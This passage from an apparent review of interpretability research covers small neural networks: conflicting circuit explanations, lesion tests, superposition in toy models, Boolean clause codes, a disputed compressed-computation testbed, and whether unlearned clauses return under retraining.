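Méloux and colleagues used enumeration to ask whether a network has a single correct explanation. They define an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they have different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different neurons.

They searched in two directions. The circuit-first search takes each possible circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and of the connections between them, and runs it with the rest of the network deleted. The XOR network described earlier could have 85 perfect circuits with only 64 subsets of hidden neurons because circuits can also differ in their connections. If a circuit gets every answer right, the search goes through it layer by layer. For each neuron, it looks for a cut-off that divides the activations into 0s and 1s, then notes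 which logic gate the neuron would be computing. Many neurons allow several readings, and these can be combined in many ways across a circuit, so the 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations between them.

The algorithm-first search starts from a formula, such as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), assigns its intermediate steps to neurons, and then patches those neurons. An assignment passes if the network's answer always changes exactly as the formula predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas this way in the same network and found 159 different assignments that passed, with at least one for each formula.

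They repeated the searches on many networks with two inputs and two equal hidden layers, trained on gates such as AND, OR, XOR and "A implies B". As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of passing assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one passing assignment. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped any circuit that contained more than 70% of the network.

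Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that computed a gate by chance had several explanations.

Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues examined another XOR network in detail and found 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. They tried 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four passed. One was (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and another was NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)). De Morgan's laws turn one into the other, and both use the same neurons. They differ only in whether a high activation stands for 1 or for 0. The explanations differ more substantially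 about location, because the value of A OR B could sit in either of two neurons in the first hidden layer.

The circuit interpretations include near-duplicates as well. For one circuit in that network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings, and the first two agree on every neuron except the output. Call the two neurons that feed it p and q. In one reading the output computes NOT p, and in the other it computes q AND NOT p. These differ only when p and q are both 0, which none of the four inputs produces. An experimenter could distinguish the readings by clamping both neurons low, because the output should then be 1 under the first and 0 under the second. However, this would force the network into a state it never reaches by itself, with the risks that Grant and colleagues describe.

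The headline numbers therefore include both real conflicts and differences of notation. Removing the trivial variants would still leave more than one explanation, because the circuits use different neurons and connections.

Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons each. They enumerated circuits only in the narrow final part and found 3,209 that worked. A larger network can evidently have thousands of valid circuits, but the part they searched was only the size of a toy network, and nobody can run the same count on a layer of 128 neurons.

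### Replies to the finding of many explanations

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues suggest themselves, is that several explanations may do no harm if each predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. The comparison works as long as the explanations give the same predictions for every experiment people want to run, but the two readings of p and q give different predictions for what happens when both neurons are clamped low.

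Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists minimality as a standard criterion for circuits, along with faithfulness and completeness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ranks four strengths of minimality. The weakest requires only that at least one component can't be removed, and the strongest requires the smallest possible faithful circuit. The levels in between matter in cases like the cancelling pair, where the network still works if both neurons are removed but not if only one is.

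*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that even the strongest version of minimality can fail to pick out one explanation. In its example, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the same binary input, and the output is A OR B. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. {A} and {B} tie for smallest, and since swapping the nodes leaves the network unchanged, no criterion that treats them alike can choose between the two circuits. {A, B} is the only circuit that describes what the network does, but it fails even the weakest test of minimality because either node can be removed without changing the output.

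In this case, intervening on the units separates the candidate circuits, which a preference for simplicity could not do. When A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts 0. The same test on B eliminates {A}, leaving only {A, B}. The paper acknowledges that the example is limited because its designers knew which interventions would separate the candidates. Finding those interventions in a large network is an open problem.

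Researchers can also restrict how an explanation may translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that without any restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly. With non-linear translations, even randomly initialised networks passed more than 80% of the patching tests. Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but it wouldn't leave a single explanation for the small XOR networks, because some of the competing assignments already put each variable in a single neuron.

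Another objection is that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a word fragment from earlier in a sequence, but the fragments ranged from common to rare. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found on one kind of fragment generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same procedure found two different mechanisms in them.

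*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique but reports that its own alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Alternative circuits therefore seem to amount to one mechanism in some cases but not in others. The finding that several circuits can pass the same test does transfer to pretrained models. But Bayat Makou and colleagues built their circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, so their result doesn't establish how interchangeable alternative sets of neurons are.

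### Recovering a known structure from a limited number of pair lesions

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested how much a few well-chosen pair lesions add to single lesions when nobody can run every combination. The test used small networks with a known structure, built by hand instead of trained. Each had 24 components: three critical ones, three redundant (OR) pairs, three synergistic (AND) pairs, two components that each had a spare on standby, and five that did little or nothing.

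Tomaszewski measured damage as the average squared change in the output probability, divided by that probability's variance in the intact network. The interaction score was the damage from a pair lesion minus the damage from each single lesion. The score is based on damage instead of performance, so its sign is the reverse of the one in the table above, and redundancy is positive while synergy is negative.

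The network's 24 components form 276 possible pairs. The procedure lesioned every component individually but only 56 of the pairs, which were chosen without access to the components' roles. It also included eight trials that substituted one component for another. A statistical model then predicted the results of the lesions that had not been run. Tomaszewski always withheld at least one redundant and one synergistic pair, and repeated the whole procedure on 20 new random versions of the network.

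Single lesions identified the critical components perfectly, and so did simpler measures such as the size of the weights. Pair lesions made a large difference for detecting redundancy. The model with pair evidence scored 0.54 on average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the true pairs are ranked near the top. Adding up single effects scored 0.011, but this is a weak baseline because it assigns every pair an interaction of zero and so performs at chance (three pairs out of 276). Still, the model got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs.

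It failed on synergy. Its average precision was 0.016, barely above chance, and it predicted the correct sign for only 18.3% of the synergistic pairs. The small budget and the predictive model probably caused the failure, because pair lesions can detect synergy. Tomaszewski had confirmed beforehand that the lesion effects in each network matched the intended roles, so lesioning all 276 pairs would have shown the negative interactions directly.

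On withheld lesions, pair evidence cut the model's average error in predicting damage from 0.041 to 0.027. Adding up the effects of single lesions gave an error of only 0.004, because most pairs in these networks hardly interact. On the withheld pairs that Tomaszewski had picked for their interactions, adding up single effects gave an error of 0.054, while the model had an error of 0.028 with pair evidence and 0.021 when trained on single lesions alone. Pair evidence therefore improved the search for redundancy and the predictions overall, but made predictions for these interacting pairs slightly worse.

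More pair lesions did improve the predictions. In a second experiment on 30 new versions, Tomaszewski raised the number of randomly chosen pair lesions from 4 to 56. The average error fell from 0.034 to 0.015, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage rose from 0.63 to 0.88.

### Reading a lesion table

Lesioning every part of a system can mislead even when its workings are fully known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip inside an early Atari games console. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Because they disabled only one transistor at a time, some of the 1,565 may be in use but have others that can take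 over their function.

A few transistors were necessary for only one game. Each is part of some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that only that game happens to need, so Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". They suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation throughout. A network trained on one logic gate comes close to that condition, but an image classifier or a language model does not, so a neuron whose loss harms only one class or topic may be doing a more general job that the other classes or topics don't require.

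## Editing neurons that carry several features

An experimenter needs a list of the features a polysemantic neuron carries to predict what editing it will do. Nobody has such a list for a network trained on photographs or text, but researchers who define the features themselves can check which neurons carry each one after training.

### More features than hidden neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the best-known model of this kind. Its input is a list of n numbers, each of which counts as one feature. Feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the input:

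h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The same weights W write the features into the hidden layer and, transposed, read them out again. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, multiplied by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenter assigns:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when most features are active most of the time. But when Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser in a network with 20 features and about five hidden numbers, the network began to store extra features. The less important features shared space first, forming opposite pairs in which one feature's weights are the negative of the other's. More crowded arrangements followed as sparsity increased.

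Features that share a neuron can interfere, meaning that one active feature produces a false signal in the outputs of others. The ReLU at the output sets negative false signals to zero, so two features represented in opposite directions cause no error unless both are active at once. This happens less often when features are sparser.

### One neuron, two features

The smallest case has two features and one hidden neuron:

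h = x₁ − x₂, x₁′ = ReLU(h), x₂′ = ReLU(−h)

The reconstruction is perfect when only one feature is active, but when both are active, the neuron holds only their difference. For example, the input (0.8, 0.6) gives h = 0.2 and outputs of 0.2 and 0, so each output is wrong by 0.6, the smaller of the two inputs.

Whether two features should share a neuron depends on how often they are active. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features have an importance of 1. Both are active with probability p², and the square of the smaller value then averages 1/6, so the expected loss over the two outputs is p²/3. If the neuron instead represents only x₁, and the second output's bias is set to the average of x₂, the loss is the variance of x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing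 and 0.031 without it. If the second feature has only a tenth of the first one's importance, sharing gives a lower loss only when p is below 0.16.

This calculation leaves out finer adjustments to the weights and biases. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison and also trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. The best strategy changed abruptly in both the comparison and the trained networks.

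The table gives the outputs (x₁′, x₂′) after several edits to this network.

| Edit | Input (0.8, 0) | Input (0, 0.6) | Input (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0 |
| Zero the neuron | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Clamp the neuron at 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Cut the weight from the neuron to x₂′ | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0 |
| Cut the weight from x₂ to the neuron | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0 |

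Zeroing the neuron destroys both features. Mean ablation does the same here, because h averages zero when the two features are equally common.

Cutting the outgoing weight to x₂′ removes the second feature from the output and leaves the first feature's output unchanged. The hidden layer is also unchanged, as with the masked classes in image classifiers, so a new readout, ReLU(−h), would recover the second feature exactly. The interference remains too, so the last input still gives 0.2 for the first feature.

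Cutting the incoming weight from x₂ removes that feature from the neuron, so no readout from h can recover it. The output for the first feature becomes more accurate because the second no longer interferes with it. The two weight edits give identical outputs on inputs with a single active feature, so telling them apart requires looking at h or testing inputs where both features are active.

### When a hidden number isn't really a neuron

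Lesions in this model are problematic when it has more than one hidden number, because the hidden layer has no ReLU. The experimenter can therefore rotate the hidden space, and rotate the weights to match, without changing the output for any input.

Suppose four features share two hidden numbers, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₃ − x₄. Zeroing h₁ removes x₁ and x₂ and leaves the other two intact. If we rotate the hidden space by 45 degrees, the hidden numbers become (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and (h₁ + h₂)/√2, and the network still computes the same function. But if we then zero the first hidden number, an input with only x₁ = 1 produces 0.5 at both x₁′ and x₃′. Every feature is now reproduced at half strength, with a false copy in another output. Neither set of results is more correct, because the choice of axes was arbitrary.

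Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for hidden activations whose individual axes are meaningful, usually because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. By that standard, a transformer's MLP layers have neurons but its residual stream does not. The argument doesn't depend on model size, so it also applies to large models.

Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer made features line up with neurons. Many neurons carried one feature each when features were dense, and more became polysemantic as sparsity rose. But this version has its own weakness, because copying the input doesn't require a ReLU, and training raises the biases where possible until the neurons behave linearly.

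So they trained the network to compute the absolute value of each feature, with inputs now ranging from −1 to 1. A ReLU network can do this with two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 sparse features and only 40 neurons, the trained network still usefully approximated the absolute values of more than 40 features.

Many neurons in these networks had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations all come from the primary feature, so an experimenter who looks only at those would think the neuron carries a single feature and would not expect an edit to damage the secondary ones.

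In the other pattern, some neurons cancel errors introduced by others. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has input weights of 2 for x₁ and −½ for x₂, and output weights of ½ and 2. When x₁ = 1, its activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output and a false 4 to the second. When x₂ = −1, its activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. A second neuron pushes the second output down whenever x₁ is positive, and the output ReLU sets any negative result to zero. Deleting the second neuron would leave both features in place, but the false 4 would remain in the second output.

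### Making each neuron carry one feature

Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising hidden activity, but this increased the loss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) asked in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* whether a network could have monosemantic neurons, which respond to one feature each, without this increase in loss.

Their main task has 512 features, about eight of which are active at a time. A fixed random projection compresses them into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover all 512 from those, usually with 1,024 ReLU neurons. To classify a neuron, they switched on each feature alone at full strength and called the neuron monosemantic if one feature produced more than 99.9% of its total activation.

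Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Training had settled in different local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. At the highest learning rate in one comparison, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low learning rates, a large share of the neurons responded to most of the features. Lesioning one neuron can therefore remove a single feature in one network but disturb hundreds in another that performs equally well on the same data.

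The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron at zero until its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and interference from other features is usually too weak to do that. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1, low enough that no neuron was active. Because inactive ReLU neurons receive no gradient, the researchers let the biases drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate, and stopped the drift for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with comparable loss.

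Extra neurons helped as well. With more neurons than features, the networks that started from negative biases did slightly better than the others. With 256 to 512 neurons they did slightly worse, and with 128 or fewer there was no visible difference. The headline result therefore comes from networks with twice as many neurons as features. Monosemanticity didn't raise the loss there, but the wide layer costs more computation, and making the weights sparse to save on it hurt performance badly. (A later section covers transformers trained with sparse weights.)

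Even the most monosemantic networks kept a band of about 65 polysemantic neurons, roughly one for each of the 64 numbers in the input. The band had 33 neurons when the input had 32 numbers, and 130 when it had 128. To find out what the band does, Jermyn and colleagues split the network by the sign of the biases and measured what each part contributed to the output. The band adds a small amount to every output, roughly 0.09 to 0.16 times the feature's strength. Contributions from a single hidden layer add up, so deleting a feature's only monosemantic neuron should leave about that much of the feature in the output.

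When two monosemantic neurons represent the same feature, neither is redundant. Each ReLU neuron can put one bend in the line that relates the feature's strength to its output. One bend lets the network filter out weak signals, which are probably interference, and the second lets it follow strong signals more accurately. Deleting either neuron should therefore make the network's estimate of the feature less accurate without erasing the feature.

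The method was fragile. On the absolute-value task, a negative starting bias wasn't enough by itself, and the local minima no longer had equal losses, with the more monosemantic ones having lower losses. Monosemantic neurons also nearly vanished once the average input had 128 active features, twice as many as its 64 numbers. Jermyn and colleagues could not determine what algorithm the most polysemantic networks use, even though they had invented every feature themselves and tried clamping neurons, among other techniques.

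### Boolean clauses spread over several neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found a more readable kind of sharing in networks trained on logical formulas. The network in their main example has 16 true-or-false inputs, one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and a single output. It learns a formula of eight clauses, such as "x₃ AND x₁₁", and should output "true" if at least one clause holds. Each input variable belongs to exactly one clause.

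Training gave each clause a group of neurons. Adler and colleagues call this group the clause's code, and they call the arrangement feature channel coding. Both of the clause's variables have positive weights on every neuron in its code, so each of those neurons computes the same AND. The codes overlap, and neuron 4 belongs to four of them. Eight neurons would have been enough without any overlap, because one neuron can compute one clause, as ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b) with a suitable b.

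Overlap between codes creates false signals. If x₃ and x₄ are both true, no clause holds, because they belong to different clauses. But both variables have positive weights on neurons 0 and 4, so those neurons still become active. Two things counteract this. First, two of the six neurons in the code for "x₃ AND x₁₁" produce a weaker total than all six would. Second, while some neurons, the positive witnesses, have a positive weight to the output, others, the negative witnesses, have a negative weight and count as evidence for "false". Neuron 3 is a negative witness with positive weights from x₃ and x₄, so it lowers the output when both are true. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so it stays mostly inactive when "x₃ AND x₁₁" is true.

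This account predicts that zeroing a positive witness will weaken every clause whose code includes it, with the largest effect on clauses with short codes. Any resulting errors should mostly be false negatives. Zeroing a negative witness should instead cause false positives, on inputs such as x₃ and x₄ together. An experimenter who tested only inputs where the formula holds could easily conclude that negative witnesses do nothing.

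The table applies the account to three of the codes that Adler and colleagues list.

| Clause | Neurons in its code | Lost if neuron 6 goes | Lost if the first clause's six neurons go |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Removing a clause by deleting all of its neurons would therefore do serious damage to its neighbours. The outgoing weights offer no way round this. In the two-feature network each feature had its own output, so cutting one outgoing weight silenced one feature. Here every clause on a neuron reaches the single output through the same weight, and cutting it is the same as deleting the neuron. To take out one clause, the experimenter has to cut the weights from x₃ and x₁₁ into the six neurons and leave the neurons running for the other clauses.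 (The next section covers attempts to make networks trained on Boolean formulas unlearn.)

These predictions come from the weights, as does the evidence for the codes. Adler and colleagues recovered formulas by taking the absolute values of the first-layer weights and pairing each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. When the network had seen enough training data to generalise well, this nearly always recovered the whole formula. That is strong evidence that the codes exist, but it doesn't measure how much the network's answer changes when a neuron is removed. For networks with more than one hidden layer, they propose a way to separate the codes layer by layer, but call their preliminary results limited.

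The example also shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when they aren't scarce, since 16 neurons could have handled eight clauses separately. Adler and colleagues suggest that there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping one. This explanation fits Jermyn and colleagues' findings on local minima, but nobody has proved it.

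### Storing features and computing with them

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that n neurons can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with n but, for a broad class of logical tasks, can compute at most on the order of n²/log n functions of them. That is still far more than n. They also construct a network, with weights set by design, that comes close to this limit.

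Trained networks may fall far short of the theoretical limit. When Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons on formulas with four variables per clause, errors began to build up once there were as many clauses as neurons. The theory covers different tasks, so these results don't contradict it, but they raise the question of whether ordinary training ever produces a network that computes more functions than it has neurons.

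The number of dimensions a layer needs depends partly on how errors are counted. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed a layer that must compute the AND of every pair among m stored features, with k active at a time. The stored vector needs about 16k log m dimensions for the average number of wrong outputs to approach zero, but only about 8k log m for all outputs to be right on almost every input. Choosing better thresholds for the outputs lowers these figures to 4k log m and 2k log m. All four figures assume that k is very small compared with m. The first standard needs more dimensions because all the outputs are computed from the same stored vector, so a rare input can cause many errors at once.

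### A testbed without the thing it was built to contain

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for splitting a network's weights into components, ideally one for each thing the network does. As a hard test case, the paper uses a small network that performs more computations than it has neurons. The network has 50 ReLU neurons and must compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1.

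The obvious solution is to give 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature costs an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network's error was lower, at about 0.06. It treated all 100 inputs alike and spread the computation for each one over several neurons. This looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues weren't sure that it was, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

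The splitting method seemed to work, producing 100 components that each handled one input. To check them, Braun and colleagues deleted half the components at random. The output hardly changed if they spared the components for the active inputs, and became much worse if they didn't.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to a side effect of the architecture. The network first embeds the 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, using a fixed matrix E. A residual connection carries this embedding past the neurons, and the transpose Eᵀ reads out the total. The output is therefore

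EᵀE x + V ReLU(Ux)

where U and V are the neurons' effective incoming and outgoing weights. If the random directions were exactly perpendicular, EᵀE x would equal x and the neurons would only have to supply ReLU(x). They are only nearly perpendicular, so EᵀE = I − M, where M is a matrix of small leaks between inputs. For the output to match x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to supply

ReLU(x) + Mx

Braun and colleagues had, without intending to, set their network a different task.

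The extra term probably makes the task easier because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 has a linear part, x/2. The leak matrix M adds to this linear part in about half of the directions in the input space and cancels some of it in the rest. Fifty neurons can then act mainly on the directions where there is most to gain. Consistent with this, the trained neurons' weights lay mostly within the 50 directions in which M is positive.

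Bhagat and colleagues tested the explanation by changing M. With M set to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs did no better than the solution that ignores half the inputs. With random leaks, the loss fell steadily until the leaks reached a typical size of about 0.03, which is about as much as random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap, and then rose again. When they took a network trained with leaks and continued training it without them, its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution, so the leaks weren't merely helping training find a good solution that would also work without them. The case against the original reading is strong, although they didn't fully reverse-engineer the network, hence the "probably" in their title.

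Lesioning neurons was unlikely to reveal the mistake, because each input's output did depend on several neurons and each neuron did affect several outputs, as superposition predicts. The deletion test was also sound evidence that the components matched the network's weights. The experimenters had the rule behind the data slightly wrong, and only a change to the training labels revealed this. Knowing that rule is supposed to be the main advantage of using a toy network.

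*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applied a newer splitting method to the same network. Like the older method, it found 100 components in the incoming weights, but it treated the outgoing weights as a single block, which the older method had split into about 100 pieces. Without a correct account of the network, researchers could not independently judge which description was better.

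### The same network with a different loss

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the testbed's residual connection, so that the target is exactly ReLU(x) for each of the 100 inputs. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so this is partly a self-correction. When trained on squared error, the network still used one neuron for each of half the inputs and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

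The exponent matters because ignoring a feature causes one large error, while sharing neurons causes small errors in many outputs. For a single error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.12, the squares add up to 1 and 1.44, so squared error favours ignoring the feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.02, so the new loss strongly favours sharing. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly over the features.

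The shared solution has a fourth-power loss about 28 times lower than the solution that ignores half of the inputs. It works much like the Boolean codes. Each feature has a codeword of five to seven neurons on which its incoming weight is large (about 0.34), and its weights to all other neurons are slightly negative. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The outgoing weights approximately invert the incoming ones.

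Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim confirmed the codewords with a variant of patching. They took the activations that one feature produces, placed them on the codeword neurons of a second feature, and checked which output was largest. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was largest. So the network identifies a feature by which neurons are active, and their exact values matter little. The test is fairly easy to pass, because the second feature's output only has to be the largest and its value doesn't have to be right.

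Based on the codewords, zeroing one neuron should weaken 10 to 12 features by about a fifth each and destroy none. In the network trained on squared error, zeroing a working neuron should destroy one feature and leave the others alone. Both networks have 50 neurons and the same target function, and they differ only in the exponent of the loss.

The choice of neurons for each codeword is close to arbitrary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from codewords they designed to overlap as little as possible, with only three adjustable numbers: a weight for neurons in the codeword, a weight for neurons outside it, and a scale for the outgoing weights. The best of these networks came within 12% of the trained network's loss. The remaining gap comes from the exact values of the trained weights, which they can only partly explain. For example, neurons that belong to more codewords have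 smaller weights, but the weights vary even when every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

This makes the testbed useful again, because the answer a splitting method should recover is now largely known. It doesn't show that computation in superposition is common, since the network needed an unusual loss to produce it and the usual loss again produced one neuron per feature. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, adds that toy models from 2022 involve largely trivial computation and cannot easily separate the two phenomena because their hidden layers are narrower than their inputs. Newgas trained a network on the AND of every pair of inputs and found dense circuits, whereas the theoretical constructions for that task are sparse, so gradient descent can evidently find solutions that the theory doesn't describe.

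*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recasts the dispute as a decoding question about what kind of readout can recover the features from a trained layer. This question can be asked about a network of any size, but there is much less evidence about depth. Braun and colleagues built a two-layer version of their network, with 25 neurons in each layer, but it kept the random embedding and the residual connection that caused the original problem. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether shared codes still form when a network has several layers, and whether later layers would learn to correct the errors that sharing causes. If they do, deleting a neuron in an early layer could do less harm than expected from its codewords.

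## Deleting what a small network has learned, and testing whether it returns

An edit can stop a network from showing what it has learned while leaving most of the learning in the weights. One way to test for this is to train the edited network further and compare it with a network that never learned the same thing. The edited network should recover with a little training if the edit only suppressed what it had learned, but should need about as much training as the other network if the edit removed it. The comparison is needed because any network will eventually learn a simple rule, given enough examples.

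### Erasing one clause of a formula

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran this test on Boolean networks like those Adler and colleagues decoded. These networks store their clauses by feature channel coding and have a single output, so removing an output unit can't erase just one clause. The formulas had four to eight clauses, and the researchers erased one in most set-ups and two in the rest.

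Kodama and colleagues compared three ways of erasing a network's ability to detect a target clause. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the error on inputs that satisfy the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, records how much each weight changes, and subtracts those changes from the original network's weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original's output probabilities on data without the target clause. They tuned each method so that the network stopped detecting the target clause but still detected the others.

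They then retrained the edited networks for 60 steps. The table gives the median number of steps before a network again detected 80% of the inputs that satisfy the erased clause. (The paper calls the unit both a step and an epoch.)

| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on other clauses | Retrained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never got there) | 9 |
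| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% never got there) | 10 |
| Distillation | 17 | no run got there | no run got there |

Surprisingly, the erased clause often came back after gradient ascent or the task-vector method, even though the retraining data contained no examples of it (middle column). When clauses shared variables, the rate at which the erased clause failed to return fell to 17% for gradient ascent and to zero for the task-vector method, but was still 94% for distillation.

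Gradient ascent and the task-vector method hardly changed the direction of the weights, which may explain these results. Kodama and colleagues measured the cosine distance between each network's weights before and after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular, separately for neurons that push the output towards "true" and neurons that push it towards "false". The distances were 0.000 and 0.002 for gradient ascent, 0.004 and 0.017 for the task-vector method, and 1.013 and 0.989 for distillation.

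Distillation's large distances are weaker evidence that the clause was gone, because the new network started from random weights and its neurons would not be expected to match the original's one by one, whether or not it had learned the clause. The retraining results are better evidence, but they also have limits. Distilled networks failed to relearn the clause even from data that included it, partly because retraining was short and its learning rate was a fiftieth of distillation's. The experiment also lacks a network trained from scratch without the clause, which would show whether learning it for the first time normally takes 17 steps.

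Another weakness is that the 80% criterion counts only correct detections. A network that answered "true" to every input would pass, and training only on inputs that satisfy some clause pushes a network toward doing that. This may explain part of the recovery from unrelated clauses. It is less likely to explain the recovery on the full original dataset, which must have included inputs where the answer is "false".

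### Does recovery retrace the erasure?

Kodama and colleagues also asked whether retraining undoes the erasure or finds a new way to detect the clause. For each hidden neuron, they took the weights from one clause's variables and compared two changes: d₀, made by the erasure, and d, made by the retraining. They split d into a part parallel to d₀ and a part perpendicular to it, and calculated

parallel fraction = ‖d∥‖ / ‖d‖

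For a clause of four variables, a change in a random direction would score about 0.42 on average. Average scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 after task-vector erasure and from 0.71 to 1.00 after gradient ascent, where the average for the erased clause was at least 0.85. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding and that random drift does not explain it well.

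The high scores may be less informative than they seem, because the symmetry of the task could produce them. A training step changes the weight from variable xⱼ to a neuron in proportion to δxⱼ, where δ is the error signal reaching that neuron. When an input satisfies the clause, the clause's variables all equal 1, so their weights all change by the same amount. Erasure therefore moves four weights along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), and retraining on the same clause must move them along the same line. On inputs that satisfy other clauses, the erased clause's variables are true about equally often, so the average change is also along that line.

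The fraction also doesn't depend on sign, so a network that moved even further from its original weights would score just as high. The return of detection is better evidence that the weights moved back. A sharper test would compare the pattern of changes across neurons, which symmetry doesn't determine.

### When a fact has a second copy

An experimenter can also look for leftover knowledge without retraining, by asking a question whose answer depends on the edited fact. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) did this with small language models trained entirely on made-up facts. Each fact links a subject, a relationship and an object, as in "Mary works at Acme", but is written in arbitrary tokens. The basic version had 120,000 subjects, each with six relationships, and 400 possible objects per relationship. A transformer with six blocks and 31 million parameters learned about 95% of these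 facts.

They edited facts in three ways. Full fine-tuning retrains the weights without restriction. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) limits each weight change to a product of two thin matrices. The width of those matrices, called the rank, ranged from 32 to 128, and a rank of 256 would impose no restriction. ROME calculates a direct change to MLP weights that alters one fact while disturbing other activations as little as possible.

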